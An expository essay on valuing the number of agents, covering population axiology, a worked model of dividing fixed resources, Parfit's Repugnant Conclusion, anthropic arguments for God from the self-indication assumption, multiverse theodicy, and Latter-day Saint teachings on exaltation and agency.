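# Maximizing the Number of Agents as a Long-Term Value

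## What it means to value the number of agents

In some value systems, it is good in itself for the world to contain more agents, or more powerful ones, and people should steer the long-run future accordingly. Versions of this idea appear in theology about why God would create anyone, religious commands to have children, utilitarian arguments for settling other planets, and proposals for artificial intelligence designed solely to expand what people can do. Philosophers study the underlying question in population ethics. Population axiology is the part of that field that ranks outcomes containing different numbers of people.

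Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, one of the main texts of classical utilitarianism, pointed out that someone who wants the most happiness should want the population to grow until the number of people times their average happiness peaks, which is generally not the point where average happiness is highest. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth posed the same problem as a calculus exercise in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879). The modern debate starts with the philosopher Derek Parfit in the 1980s.

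None of the three valued the number of agents alone, and hardly anyone does. People who want more agents usually want more of something that agents have, such as happiness or freedom, and much confusion comes from treating these two goals as the same.

### Who counts

An agent is a being that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings, whether or not it has feelings. Agents can be hard to count under this definition. In an office with fifty employees, for example, it is unclear whether the thermostat and the company itself also count as agents.

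The number of agents in an office of fifty people depends on how much of a mind an agent needs. On the standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes it, a being acts when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. That gives fifty agents, or fifty-one if the company can have intentions distinct from its members', which philosophers dispute. Daniel Dennett proposed a looser test, which attributes beliefs and goals to a thing whenever doing so predicts its behavior well. The office thermostat arguably passes, because attributing to it the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts when it will switch on the heating. Counting the company, that makes fifty-two. Barandiaran and colleagues require only a unified being that regulates its exchanges with its environment and keeps itself alive, with or without mental states.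 Their definition excludes the thermostat but includes bacteria, so the office contains trillions of agents, nearly all of them in people's guts. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, attributes part of the difficulty of defining agency to philosophers' habit of starting from human intentional action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

On some of these definitions, a lawyer could also add an agent by splitting the company in two, even if nobody is born and nobody's life changes. Someone who wants more agents for their own sake must either welcome the split or explain why the extra company doesn't count.

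Most people would explain the value of agents in terms of moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. A company's employees are moral patients. Nearly everyone would agree that a thermostat isn't, and the company's own interests presumably matter only because of the people who own it, work for it or buy from it. So something can count as an agent without being a moral patient. The reverse is also possible, since a newborn can suffer long before it can pursue much of anything.

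Even if the agents to be counted are moral patients, their number depends on which animals qualify. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that at any time in its recent history the Earth has hosted billions of mammals, trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. Giving every insect the same weight as a mammal makes the total about a billion times larger than counting only mammals, so human population growth barely changes it.

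The last term is intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. A government that wants more babies so that someone will pay for pensions does not value the number of people intrinsically. The obvious test is to imagine two worlds that differ only in their number of agents and ask whether the one with more is better. If everyone has a good life, though, worlds with different numbers of people can't match in both total and average welfare, so an intuition about numbers is almost always partly an intuition about welfare.

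### Heads, welfare and power

"More agents" can mean a larger headcount, a larger sum of welfare or a larger sum of power, where an agent's power is the range of things it can bring about. If a hundred miserable people join a village of a hundred contented people, the headcount doubles but the sum of welfare falls. If a doctor cures the villagers' back pain, welfare rises but the headcount stays the same. If each villager inherits money and never spends it, the villagers have more power because they could do things they couldn't do before, but their welfare may not change.

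Power is also harder to add up than happiness. Ana's happiness can simply be added to Ben's. But suppose either of them can set the only sluice gate above the village. Each of them, considered alone, controls the water level, but they can't both have their way if they want different levels, and adding their power together counts the same gate twice. AI researchers have proposed formal measures of power in bits, and these have the same problem.

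With welfare, the theory is much further along. Let N be the number of people who ever live and W the sum of their lifetime welfare, on a scale where zero marks the threshold at which a life becomes worth living. Three standard ways to compute the value V of an outcome are:

- the total view: V = W
- the average view: V = W / N
- the critical-level view: V = W − αN, where α is a constant, usually positive

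On the critical-level view, each extra life contributes its welfare minus α, so a life has to be better than barely worth living to improve the world. Setting α to zero gives the total view. A pure headcount view would be V = N, which does not depend on welfare.

Hilary Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that the total and the average always rank outcomes the same way when the number of people, N, is fixed, and a constant α doesn't change this. Ordinary policy questions therefore give little guidance about which formula to hold. Tarsney and Thomas give a stylized case where N varies and the two rankings differ: ten billion people exist, all at welfare 1, and someone can either raise them all to 2 or create n new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better once n exceeds about 6.7 billion. On the average view, raising existing people's welfare is better however large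 n is, because creating people always leaves the average below 1.5.

### Splitting one hundred units

The welfare levels in those cases are stipulated, but in practice more people often means less for each. Suppose N agents share R = 100 units of resources equally. Each gets r = 100/N, and a life with share r is worth v(r). We can then ask which N is best.

If v(r) = ln r, the natural logarithm, a life on one unit is worth zero, a life on less is worse than nothing, and each doubling of the share adds the same amount of value. The forum post *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism* works through this case because people's self-reported happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of their income. The total value is N ln(100/N), which is 4.6 for one agent and 23 for ten. It peaks at N = 100/e, about 36.8, so the best whole number of agents is 37. Each agent then has about 2.7 units and a life worth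 about 1. Past the peak the total falls, reaching zero at N = 100.

With the same resources and the same v, the best number of agents depends heavily on one's values. On the total view it is 37. On the average view it is one for any v that rises with r, because an agent is best off with all the resources. With a critical level of α = 1 it is about 14. A headcount maximizer who refuses to create lives worse than nothing chooses 100, where each life is worth nothing, and one who doesn't refuse has no reason to stop at 100.

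Now change v and keep everything else.

| N | Share r | Total with v = ln r | Total with v = √r | Total with v = r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 23.0 | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| 37 | 2.7 | 36.8 | 60.8 | 270 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −46,052 | 1,000 | 1 |

With v = √r, the total is 10√N, which grows without limit, so there is always a reason to divide the resources further, even though each life is worth only 0.1 at ten thousand agents and 0.01 at a million. With v = r², the total is 10,000/N, so a single agent should get everything. That agent resembles, on a smaller scale, Robert Nozick's "Utility Monster", an imagined being who gains more happiness from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up.

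The pattern follows from comparing what a new agent adds with what the others lose. The new agent adds welfare v(r) to the total, but its share r comes from the others, who together lose about r × v′(r), where v′(r) is the welfare a life gains per unit of extra resource. The total stops growing when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when v′(r) = v(r)/r. Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, express this condition as marginal utility equaling average utility. For the logarithm, it holds at r = e. For the square root, the loss is always half the gain, so adding agents always raises the total. For r², the loss is always twice the gain, so adding agents always lowers it.

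Two features of v matter here, and people tend to notice only the first. One is how sharply the curve flattens. If extra resources do less and less for someone who already has plenty, spreading them over more agents raises the total. The other is where the curve crosses zero. With the logarithm, the first unit each agent receives only brings that life up to the point of being worth living, so it adds nothing to the total. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the logarithm's negative start, not its slow growth, keeps the population down. With ln(1 + r), which has nearly the same shape as ln r but starts at zero, the total rises with every added agent, approaching 100 without reaching it. Moving the logarithm's zero point also changes the best number of agents, which is 37 if a life breaks even at one unit, about 18 if it breaks even at two, and about 3,679 if it breaks even at a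 hundredth of a unit. Each of those 3,679 lives is still worth 1, so a tiny share doesn't have to mean a bad life. Nakano and Nishimura describe the limiting case, in which the break-even level falls to nothing and the optimal population goes to infinity. They also show that a positive critical level prevents this. With v = √r and α = 1, for instance, the best number is 25.

We know less about the real v than the curves suggest. Partha Dasgupta's *Birth and Death* reports that the stronger the aversion to risk and inequality, the lower the optimum living standard, which approaches the zero point in the limit. The model reproduces this with v = 1 − 1/r, which crosses zero at one unit, as the logarithm does, but flattens faster, and the best number rises from 37 to 50. But Eric Maskin's *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death* questions whether either kind of aversion is a good reason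 to believe that v flattens. Aversion to inequality concerns how to combine different people's welfare, which the total view simply adds, and aversion to risk concerns choices between gambles, which the model doesn't contain. The survey evidence behind the logarithm is a better reason, but it comes from living humans comparing their own lives and is little help in locating zero. This is a large gap, because halving the break-even level doubles the best population.

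The fixed pool is also an assumption, since people produce things. If the resources available were N + √N instead of 100, each share would be slightly above one unit for any N. Even with v = ln r, the total would then grow forever while the value of each life fell toward zero. The pool can also be shared across generations. Nakano and Nishimura assume that one generation lives at a time and ask how many generations there should be. With a stock of 150 units that never grows, and a contribution of log c from a generation that consumes c, the answer is 55, or about 150/e, as before. When production is efficient enough, the best number of generations is infinite.

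The enthusiasm for agents is the same in all of these variants, yet the best number of agents ranges from one to infinity. Under the total view, whether many agents or a single one is best depends on the shape of v, including its zero point. The same is true when adding up power. If an agent with r units has r options, and its power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of r, then total power also peaks at about 37 agents.

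### The mere addition argument

The square-root column of the table shows the result that has dominated this subject, which Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, called the Repugnant Conclusion. On this conclusion, compared with ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger number of people whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though their lives are barely worth living. Parfit calls the larger population Z and imagines its members living painlessly on "muzak and potatoes". The conclusion follows directly from the total view. The Pomona College teaching handout *Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion* (2021) compares 100 people at welfare 1.0, a total of 100, with 50,000 people at 0.0033, a total of 165.

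The problem has lasted because Parfit reached nearly the same conclusion without assuming the total view, so dropping that view does not resolve it. The handout's numbers make the steps of his argument easy to check.

World A contains 100 people at welfare level 1.0. World A+ contains the same 100 people at the same level, plus 100 others at 0.4, whose lives are well worth living. In Parfit's version, the two groups live on opposite sides of the Atlantic before anyone has crossed it, so the second group does not make the first worse off, and nobody treats anyone unjustly. It is hard to say for whom A+ would be worse than A, and Parfit thinks most people could not honestly wish that the second group had never lived.

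Now suppose the environment changes and everyone in A+ ends up at 0.8. The first group loses 0.2 each and the second gains 0.4 each. The same 200 people exist before and after, so we no longer have to compare populations of different sizes. The total rises from 140 to 160, and the inequality disappears. Anyone who denies that this is an improvement has to hold that small losses to the best-off matter more than bigger gains to an equal number of worse-off people. Finally, the two groups make contact across the Atlantic and become a single population, B, with no change in anyone's welfare.

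So B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A. B is therefore not worse than A, which means that 200 people at 0.8 are no worse than 100 people at 1.0, although most people start out believing the opposite.

The argument can be repeated. Adding 200 people with welfare 0.32 to B, then equalizing everyone's welfare at 0.64, produces C. Each round doubles the population and cuts each person's welfare by a fifth.

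| World | People and welfare level | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 100 at 1.0, 100 at 0.4 | 140 | 0.7 |
| B | 200 at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |
| C | 400 at 0.64 | 256 | 0.64 |
| After 10 rounds | 102,400 at 0.107 | about 11,000 | 0.107 |
| After 20 rounds | about 105 million at 0.012 | about 1.2 million | 0.012 |

The chain shows only that the larger population is not worse than the smaller one, whereas the Repugnant Conclusion says it is better. To get from "not worse" to "better", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* entry explicitly assumes that any two populations are comparable. Parfit instead gives a second argument, in which every step is an improvement. It starts from a version of A+ in the far future and moves to Alpha, a world where both of the original groups are better off, at level 105, and a vast number of additional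 groups live at level 45 on other planets. In the next world, the best-off group loses a little, while an equally large group from level 45 gains far more. Enough steps of these two kinds lead to lives barely worth living, and it is hard to identify the step that makes things worse.

The average view blocks the mere addition argument because A+ has an average of 0.7 against A's 1.0. A critical level of 0.5 also blocks it, since each newcomer at 0.4 then subtracts 0.1 from the value of the world. But with that critical level, creating five people in torment, at −1 each, is better than adding the hundred newcomers, because the five lower the value of the world by only 7.5 and the newcomers lower it by 10. Philosophers call this serious problem the Sadistic Conclusion, and the average view has it too. Greaves surveys theorems proving that no ranking of populations can meet every requirement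 that seems compelling here.

The forum post concludes from the logarithm that the Repugnant Conclusion does not apply in the known universe. That may well be right about dividing a fixed pool. Parfit grants something close to it, because much of what Z's people consumed would go into making their lives worth living at all, so in practice Z would not produce the most happiness. But the Repugnant Conclusion is about what would be good, not what is possible. Someone who holds the total view still has to regard Z as the better world and regret that it is out of reach.

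Anyone who favors more agents, or more powerful ones, therefore owes answers to four questions:

- What do they count (heads, welfare, power or something else), and which beings do they include?
- How much quality would they give up for a larger number, and does the trade ever stop?
- What should happen when agents want incompatible things, as Ana and Ben may with the sluice gate?
- What does the view imply for how people build and use AI, where its proponents have addressed that?

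## A God who creates as many people as possible

Theologians have long asked why a perfect God would create anything, and how much. In the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas answered that God made many kinds of creature because divine goodness "could not be adequately represented by one creature alone". Aquinas cared mainly about variety, but he also thought that angels vastly outnumber material things, because God creates more of whatever is more perfect.

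Aquinas also considered and rejected the argument that God must have made many worlds, since "many good things are better than a few". By the same reasoning, he wrote, three worlds would be better than two, and so on forever, and nobody can aim at a goal that has no end.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held in the *Theodicy* (1710) that God chose the best of all possible worlds, meaning the combination of things with the most perfection. He thought multiplying the noblest kind of creature would not achieve that, and compared it to filling a library with "a thousand well-bound Vergils".

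### The self-indication assumption

The philosophers Matthew Adelstein and Amos Wollen accept the regress that Aquinas thought absurd. In their 2026 paper, *A Presumptuous Path to Theism, Modal Realism, or Axiarchism*, they argue that anyone who accepts a certain rule about probability should believe that the largest possible number of people exists. They also argue that God is one of the few things that could explain why so many people exist.

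Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories with more people in them. Adelstein illustrates this with a coin flip in *We Finally Published the Paper on the Anthropic Argument For God's Existence*. Someone flips a coin and creates one person if it lands heads and ten if it lands tails, and you are among those created. Your existence is ten times more likely if ten people are created than if one is, so you should think tails is ten times more likely than heads. The probability of tails is then 10/11, or about 91 percent.

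Under the self-indication assumption, you count only the people who, for all you know, might be you. Suppose a fair coin is flipped, and heads creates one person in a red shirt while tails creates one in red and nine in blue. If you are wearing red, heads and tails are equally likely. For the same reason, the assumption gives nobody grounds to expect an enormous number of shrimp. Critics have called the idea of "candidates for being your present self" vague, but Adelstein rejects this criticism in *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*. Either way, the count leaves out most agents and most moral patients.

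The main rival is the self-sampling assumption. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes it as the rule that you should reason as if you had been picked at random from a larger population of observers. Under this rule, the coin's probability stays at 50 percent, because there would be observers whichever way it landed.

The 2026 paper takes the self-indication assumption for granted, but Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that every alternative leads to absurd predictions. Suppose human history will contain either 100 billion or 100 quadrillion people, and you know that you are among the first 100 billion. That is true of everyone in the short history but only one person in a million in the long one. If you began by thinking the two histories equally likely, you must now think the short one a million times likelier.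 Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. The self-indication assumption cancels it exactly, because it initially makes the long history a million times likelier for containing a million times as many people.

A story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the doomsday reasoning look worse. Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam doesn't feel like hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer comes, they will be the first two people out of billions. That would be an extraordinary coincidence, so Adam should confidently expect the deer. Adelstein thinks no acceptable theory of probability could imply this. Bostrom accepts that Adam's expectation is justified, but denies that the plan can make deer appear.

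The self-indication assumption has its own awkward case, also from Bostrom. The paper's title alludes to it. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

Another objection is that your existence can't be evidence of anything, since you could never have observed its absence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) grants that this is partly right, and describes the self-indication assumption as controversial. But the objection seems to prove too much. Suppose your parents flipped a coin to decide whether to use a contraceptive that fails once in a million times. Your existence is strong evidence that they didn't use it, even though you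 couldn't have noticed not being born. A critic can answer that a neighbor could have noticed that no baby came, whereas nobody outside the universe can check whether you are in it. I don't think either side has a decisive argument, and everything that follows is conditional on the self-indication assumption.

### From ten people to absolute infinity

A theory with a trillion times as many candidates gets a trillion times the support. Adelstein and Wollen conclude that a theory with infinitely many people beats any theory with finitely many, and that a larger infinity beats a smaller one.

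Infinities come in different sizes. The smallest, aleph-null, is the number of natural numbers. Beth-1, the number of real numbers, is larger, because the real numbers include every infinite decimal. Georg Cantor proved that any collection has more sub-collections than members. A pair of objects, for instance, has four: neither object, each one alone, and both. A collection of beth-1 things therefore has a larger number of sub-collections, called beth-2, and repeating this step produces an endless sequence of larger infinities.

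To count the possible people, Adelstein starts with copies of himself that differ only in height, one for each positive real number, which gives beth-1 people. A region of space and time contains beth-1 points, and if each point can be in either of two states, there are beth-2 ways to scramble the points in his hand. If God could clone a person any number of times, including any infinite number, no infinite number is large enough to count the possible people. Cantor called a quantity this large absolute infinity, written Ω. Adelstein argues that, on the self-indication assumption, you should probably think that Ω people exist.

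The argument's last step, which relies on clones, is a weak point. Leibniz held that no two things can be exactly alike, and anyone who agrees has to reject that step. The objection doesn't affect the parts about heights and scrambled hands.

It is also unclear whether the probabilities still make sense. Ten divided by one is ten, but one infinity divided by another has no definite value. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* considers two theories on which infinitely many observers have exactly your experience, and questions whether the number of such observers is the right thing to compare. Adelstein compares infinities by size, which at least gives an answer when the sizes differ. Ω adds a further difficulty, because standard probability theory distributes probability over a set of possibilities, and Ω people would be too many to form a set.

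If the step works anyway, something has to account for Ω people, and Adelstein thinks ordinary physics can't. Eternal inflation, in which new regions of space keep forming forever, yields only aleph-null people. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality keeps branching, may yield somewhat more but never Ω. But a good God has a reason to create people and no limit on how many. If one universe is worth creating, so is another, and Adelstein thinks God would never have a reason to stop.

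Adelstein and Wollen allow two main alternatives to God. Modal realism, defended by the philosopher David Lewis, holds that every possible world exists as concretely as ours does. Axiarchism holds that some impersonal force or principle makes good things exist because they are good. Only modal realism makes no claim about value. It implies that Ω people exist because it implies that every possible person exists, including those whose lives are unbroken agony. The same number of people can therefore exist whether a creator who loves people made them or modal realism is true.

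Adelstein objects that modal realism undermines any confidence about the future. Infinitely many possible worlds match ours until one second from now and then fall apart, and you can't tell whether yours is one of them. He argues in *Breaking The Fourth Wall* that a believer in God has more reason for confidence, because a loving God would not want people to have mostly false beliefs. This helps somewhat, but a universe whose laws break down tomorrow could still contain mostly good lives, so a God who creates as much good as possible might well create that one too.

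Even infinitely strong evidence for Ω people would not be infinitely strong evidence for God, as Adelstein points out under his pen name, Bentham's Bulldog, in *Eneasz Brodski Makes Silly Mistakes*, because it would also support anything else that might produce Ω people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you start out giving God a probability of 10 percent. You think a God would have a 50 percent chance of creating Ω people, and that without a God there is a 1 percent chance that so many exist. Once you are sure that Ω people exist, the probability of God rises to about 85 percent. If you instead give a God only a 1 percent chance of creating that many, the probability of God stays at 10 percent. The argument therefore needs a view about what a good creator would want.

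### Whether more is always better

Adelstein's value premise is that it is good to create a person and give them a good life. God would have no reason to create a miserable life, so this isn't a view on which only the number of people matters. It is closer to the total view, except that God has no fixed pool of resources to divide, so he could create Ω people and make them all blissful.

Most parents of happy children would agree that creating a good life can be good. The claim that creating more good lives is always better is much stronger. On the average view, God would create only the best possible lives, and creating one of them would be as good as creating a trillion.

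Infinite populations are a problem even for someone who favors the total view. If aleph-null happy people already exist, adding ten billion more leaves their number at aleph-null. Doubling everyone's happiness doesn't raise the total either, because it was already infinite. Li and Saad (2023), in *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics*, mention Bostrom's conclusion from this kind of arithmetic that, in a world of infinite value, bringing peace to Earth would make the world no better than committing genocide would.

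The natural repair is to compare worlds person by person and call a change an improvement if some people gain and nobody loses. We can extend the rule to count an extra good life as an improvement too. God then has a reason to keep adding people, as Adelstein wants. But he has just as clear a reason to make the existing people happier, and reaching Ω doesn't mean he has finished.

### When another universe makes things worse

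Li and Saad target a related theory, in which God creates every universe that is better than nothing and no others. Philosophers use it to explain why God allows evil. Our universe contains wars and famines, but on balance it is better than nothing, so God created it along with all the better ones. The theory would also explain why the universe is mostly empty, why it could so easily have been better, and why God isn't more obvious, since universes with those features can still be better than nothing.

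The explanation works only if adding a worthwhile universe always improves things. Li and Saad challenge that assumption with a version of the mere addition argument that uses universes instead of people. It begins with ten universes so good that nothing could surpass them. For illustration, each of these scores 100 and ours scores 1. By assumption, adding our universe to the ten improves things, though it lowers the average to 91. Replacing all eleven with universes that each score slightly more than 91 then raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality, so this also looks like an improvement.

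We can keep adding universes like ours and leveling after each addition. With a tiny improvement at each leveling, a hundred universes would score about 11 each, and a thousand would score about 2 each. A thousand universes barely better than ours would therefore be better than ten unsurpassable ones. In Li and Saad's version, the final universes contain wars, genocides and famines just as bad as ours, and the main difference might be that an unfair reviewer rejects one fewer academic paper.

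If this conclusion is false, then at some step adding a worthwhile universe made things worse. Li and Saad argue that a perfect God would then not have created all the worthwhile universes. They assume that whatever worsens one collection of universes also worsens any collection that is equally good or better, just as spoiled vegetables worsen both a mediocre pizza and a good one.

Suppose that adding universe F to some collection S of worthwhile universes makes S worse, and consider the collection of all worthwhile universes except F. If this collection is at least as good as S, adding F makes it worse. If it is not as good as S, the universes it contains beyond those in S must have lowered its value, and adding F either lowers it further or leaves that loss in place. Either way, the full collection contains something that a perfect God would have left out.

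Someone who holds the total view can accept that the thousand universes are better, and Li and Saad concede that their argument poses little threat to that view. Other replies have bigger drawbacks. If only very good universes are worth creating, the chain of reasoning never reaches a universe as poor as ours, but then ours isn't worth creating and its existence is again unexplained. Some philosophers hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone who exists in both. On that view, adding a universe never makes things worse, but it never makes them better, so God had no reason to do it. A critical level for universes fails in a similar way. If ours is below the level, creating it was no improvement. If ours is above the level, so is every other universe in the chain, since they are all better than ours, and the argument still works.

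The principle about the pizzas looks more vulnerable to me. Chocolate ruins a pizza with tomato sauce but might improve one without it, and perhaps a universe that worsens one collection would improve another. Li and Saad reply that the value of our universe would then depend on universes that have no contact with it, and that what people here ought to do might depend on them too. They find that implausible but leave open that someone might identify an interaction between universes that would make this objection work.

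Adelstein and Wollen can avoid much of this. Li and Saad's chain begins with finitely many universes, and a God who wants Ω happy people could put them all in excellent universes without creating every worthwhile one. But then the number of people would no longer help explain why anyone lives in a universe like ours.

### Why God did not create other gods

Walker (2009) takes the demand for quality to its limit in *The anthropic argument against the existence of God*, arguing that a morally perfect God must do what is morally best. Creating humans, who are limited and suffer, was not best, because God could have created beings as perfect as himself. If this reasoning is correct, the existence of humans contradicts the existence of God. Adelstein and Wollen start from almost the same fact and reach the opposite conclusion.

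Many theists would reply that creating another god is impossible. Leibniz wrote that "God could not give the creature all without making of it a God", and concluded that creatures must have limits. A created god would also depend on its creator, which seems to make it inferior. And if no two things can be exactly alike, two beings with every perfection would have to be the same being. Two all-powerful beings might also face Ana and Ben's problem with the sluice gate, though if they were also perfectly wise and good, they might never disagree about the water level.

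Even if all that is right, it doesn't explain why God would create humans, since God could presumably have created only far better beings, such as Aquinas's angels. John Leslie, the best-known defender of axiarchism, accepts something close to Walker's view of what would be best. He holds that goodness requires, above all, infinitely many divine minds, and that universes exist within their thought. Latter-day Saints, who believe that humans can become gods, have another answer.

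A God with unlimited resources also doesn't have to choose between gods and humans. He could create the gods and then add the humans, whose lives are good even if they are less good. This reply best fits "no reason to stop", but it relies on the claim that adding something good but inferior always improves the whole, which Li and Saad argue against.

One can also deny that God must do what is best. The philosopher Robert Adams argued in 1972 that if God makes creatures who are not the best he could make, he wrongs none of them, provided their lives are worth living, and that loving less excellent creatures is no defect in him. There may also be no best world. Donahue (2025), in *Does science undermine the theistic multiverse?*, describes the old worry that any world could be improved by adding more sunsets or more Mozarts, so a God who must create an unsurpassable world can't create at all.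 Defenders of a divine multiverse answer that the collection of all worthwhile universes can't be surpassed, since the only changes left are to add a bad universe or remove a good one. This answer again requires every worthwhile addition to be an improvement.

### Conflict between creatures

Separate universes remove one kind of conflict. If two universes share no space, time or matter, people in one can't take land or water from people in the other, and creating a new universe leaves existing people no worse off.

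Leibniz thought that possible beings compete for existence rather than room, in "a struggle between all the possibles" won by those that together make the best whole. The struggle is only a weighing of reasons in God's mind, but some possibles must lose because they are "not compatible together in one and the same world-sequence". A Caesar who marches on Rome and a Rome on which no general ever marches are each possible, but they can't belong to the same history.

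This followed partly from Leibniz's idea of what an individual is. He believed that the complete concept of a person includes that person's relations to everything else in the world, so God couldn't move Caesar from one history to another. Leibniz also wanted God to exercise wisdom in making a real choice, which would be impossible if every possible thing existed.

A multiverse seems to solve the problem by putting the two Romes in separate universes, so that histories that would contradict each other in one place can both occur. Leibniz would not have counted these universes as separate worlds, since he defined a world as everything that exists and insisted that worlds in different times and places be "reckoned all together as one world". But that only affects what we call them, not whether both histories can exist. On Leibniz's view of individuals, God still can't give the same Caesar both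 lives.

None of this helps Ana and Ben, who live in one universe and want different water levels. Unlimited room makes their conflict harder to explain. People on a crowded planet may fight because there isn't enough to go around, but a God with Ω universes could have given Ana and Ben a river each and kept murderers away from their victims. Theists often answer that love, courage and responsibility need a shared world in which people can hurt each other. Perhaps they do, but that answer would be equally strong if God had created one universe with a few thousand people.

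Judging universes as a whole can also overlook individuals, since a universe can be better than nothing on balance even though some people in it have terrible lives. A God who wants each person to have a good life has to do more than create a universe like that. A child who dies in a famine, for example, has not had a good life unless it continues after death. Adelstein already assumes an afterlife when he argues, in *Breaking The Fourth Wall*, that God would leave nobody generally deceived.

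Donahue points out that nothing in physicists' multiverses excludes universes that a good God should never create. If space is infinite, with matter throughout, and a given region allows only finitely many arrangements of matter, then every arrangement turns up somewhere, as every face of a die does if you roll it forever. Donahue imagines a universe whose only inhabitant is a mind that appears by chance in the dark, suffers for ten billion years without relief and then ceases to exist. If a physical theory implies that such a universe exists, either the theory is wrong or God has not restricted creation to worthwhile universes.

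Donahue concludes that theists can reconcile the two only by adjusting the physics, and that they can justify doing so only if Molinism is coherent. Molinism is the view that God knows what free creatures would do in any circumstances he might put them in, and arranges the world accordingly. Molinism rules out the worst universes, but it doesn't explain the evils of ours, because a God with that knowledge could also have foreseen every war in it.

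Some theists deny that God has such knowledge. In *Rescuing the (open) theistic multiverse against two recent challenges*, Lougheed and Blank defend a version of the multiverse that does not require it. Elliot Crozat had objected that, without it, God could not be certain when creating a universe that it would turn out good enough to include. Lougheed and Blank reply that God would still know all the possible outcomes. But knowing them guarantees a worthwhile universe only if even the worst outcome is good enough, and otherwise God is gambling with the lives of the people in it.

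## Religions that call on humans to multiply or to become gods

Walker thought a perfect God would have made other gods instead of humans. Latter-day Saints, often called Mormons, believe that humans can become gods. Few religions come closer to valuing both more agents and more powerful ones. Joseph Smith, who founded the church, taught in the 1840s that God was once a man, that his children can become what he is, and that those who do will have children of their own forever.

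### Exaltation and eternal increase

Smith gave the boldest account of this in Nauvoo, Illinois, on April 7, 1844. The family and friends of King Follett, a church member who had died in an accident, had asked him to speak about the dead. Nobody took down the whole sermon, but several listeners made notes, according to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *King Follett Discourse*. According to Willard Richards's notes, in The Joseph Smith Papers' *Discourse, 7 April 1844, as Reported by Willard Richards*, Smith told the crowd that they had "got to learn how to make" themselves gods. Wilford Woodruff's notes, which The Joseph Smith Papers also reproduce, describe the method as going "from a small capacity to a great capacity".

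Smith also said that God, being greater than the others, set up laws so that "the rest could have a privilege to advance like himself". He taught that God did not make minds from nothing, because the human mind is as old as God. *The King Follett Discourse* lists both points among the sermon's main ideas. These points make it hard to say whether God increases the number of agents, and Latter-day Saints have held two views. In one, every mind has always existed as a separate individual, so the number of minds never changes and God can only make the existing ones greater. In the other, "intelligence" is a material from which God forms individuals, so he can add to their number too.

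The promise of endless children comes from *Section 132*, a revelation that Smith recorded in 1843 and that the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints holds as scripture. It concerns exaltation, which the Church's *Doctrine and Covenants Student Manual* (2017) defines as "the highest state of happiness and glory in the celestial kingdom". A couple can reach it if someone with the right priesthood authority seals their marriage for eternity and they keep the covenant. They will then be gods, with "all power" and "a continuation of the seeds forever and ever", which Church members call eternal increase. A Church president later taught that exalted people can organize matter into worlds for their descendants. God already has more than one such world, since Moses sees many inhabited lands, each called earth, in The Joseph Smith Papers' *Visions of Moses, June 1830*.

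People who are saved without such a marriage become angels, who "remain separately and singly" and serve the gods forever. They may be perfectly content, but a heaven of only angels would fall short of what God wants, because nobody there would ever have children or gain a god's power.

God says in Section 132 that he glorifies himself through this continuing work, so parents gain from having descendants instead of having to split a fixed hundred units with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each exalted couple has a thousand spirit children and one in a hundred of those becomes exalted. That makes ten new gods, or five couples. The number of new couples then grows fivefold with each generation and reaches almost ten million in the tenth, even though 99 percent of the children never become gods. Someone who wanted only as many gods as possible would be satisfied. Latter-day Saints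 also care about the other 990, and they believe that nearly all of them will reach some lesser degree of heaven.

Section 132 also authorized plural marriage. One stated purpose of giving a man ten wives was "to multiply and replenish the earth", and under its terms the wives "belong to him". In 1890 Woodruff, by then president of the Church, directed members to enter no more plural marriages.

### The war over agency

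According to *Moses 4*, another of the Church's scriptures, Satan offered before the earth existed to redeem all of humankind so that "one soul shall not be lost", and he wanted God's honor in return. God refused and cast him out because he had "sought to destroy the agency of man". Agency here means the power to make a choice and be held responsible for it, which thermostats and bacteria don't have.

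If God cared only about how many people reach heaven, he should have accepted Satan's offer to save everyone. Instead, in Latter-day Saint tradition, he lost a third of the hosts of heaven, who sided with Satan. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Moses 4:3* pairs this story with another revelation to Smith that gives a reason. According to that revelation, a servant who "is compelled in all things" earns no reward, and people have the power to do good as "agents unto themselves".

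Most Latter-day Saints today would probably say that Satan planned to force everyone to be good, though their scriptures don't describe such a plan. Barlow (2021), in *Shards of Combat*, traces the idea to 1882, when the Church's president, John Taylor, became the first leader to state it explicitly. Federal authorities were then trying to stamp out plural marriage, and Taylor accused them of doing Satan's work. James Talmage repeated the idea in 1899 without the politics, and nearly every member gradually came to take it for granted. In one lesson, children aged eight to eleven do exactly as the teacher orders for several minutes, then discuss how a whole day of it would feel.

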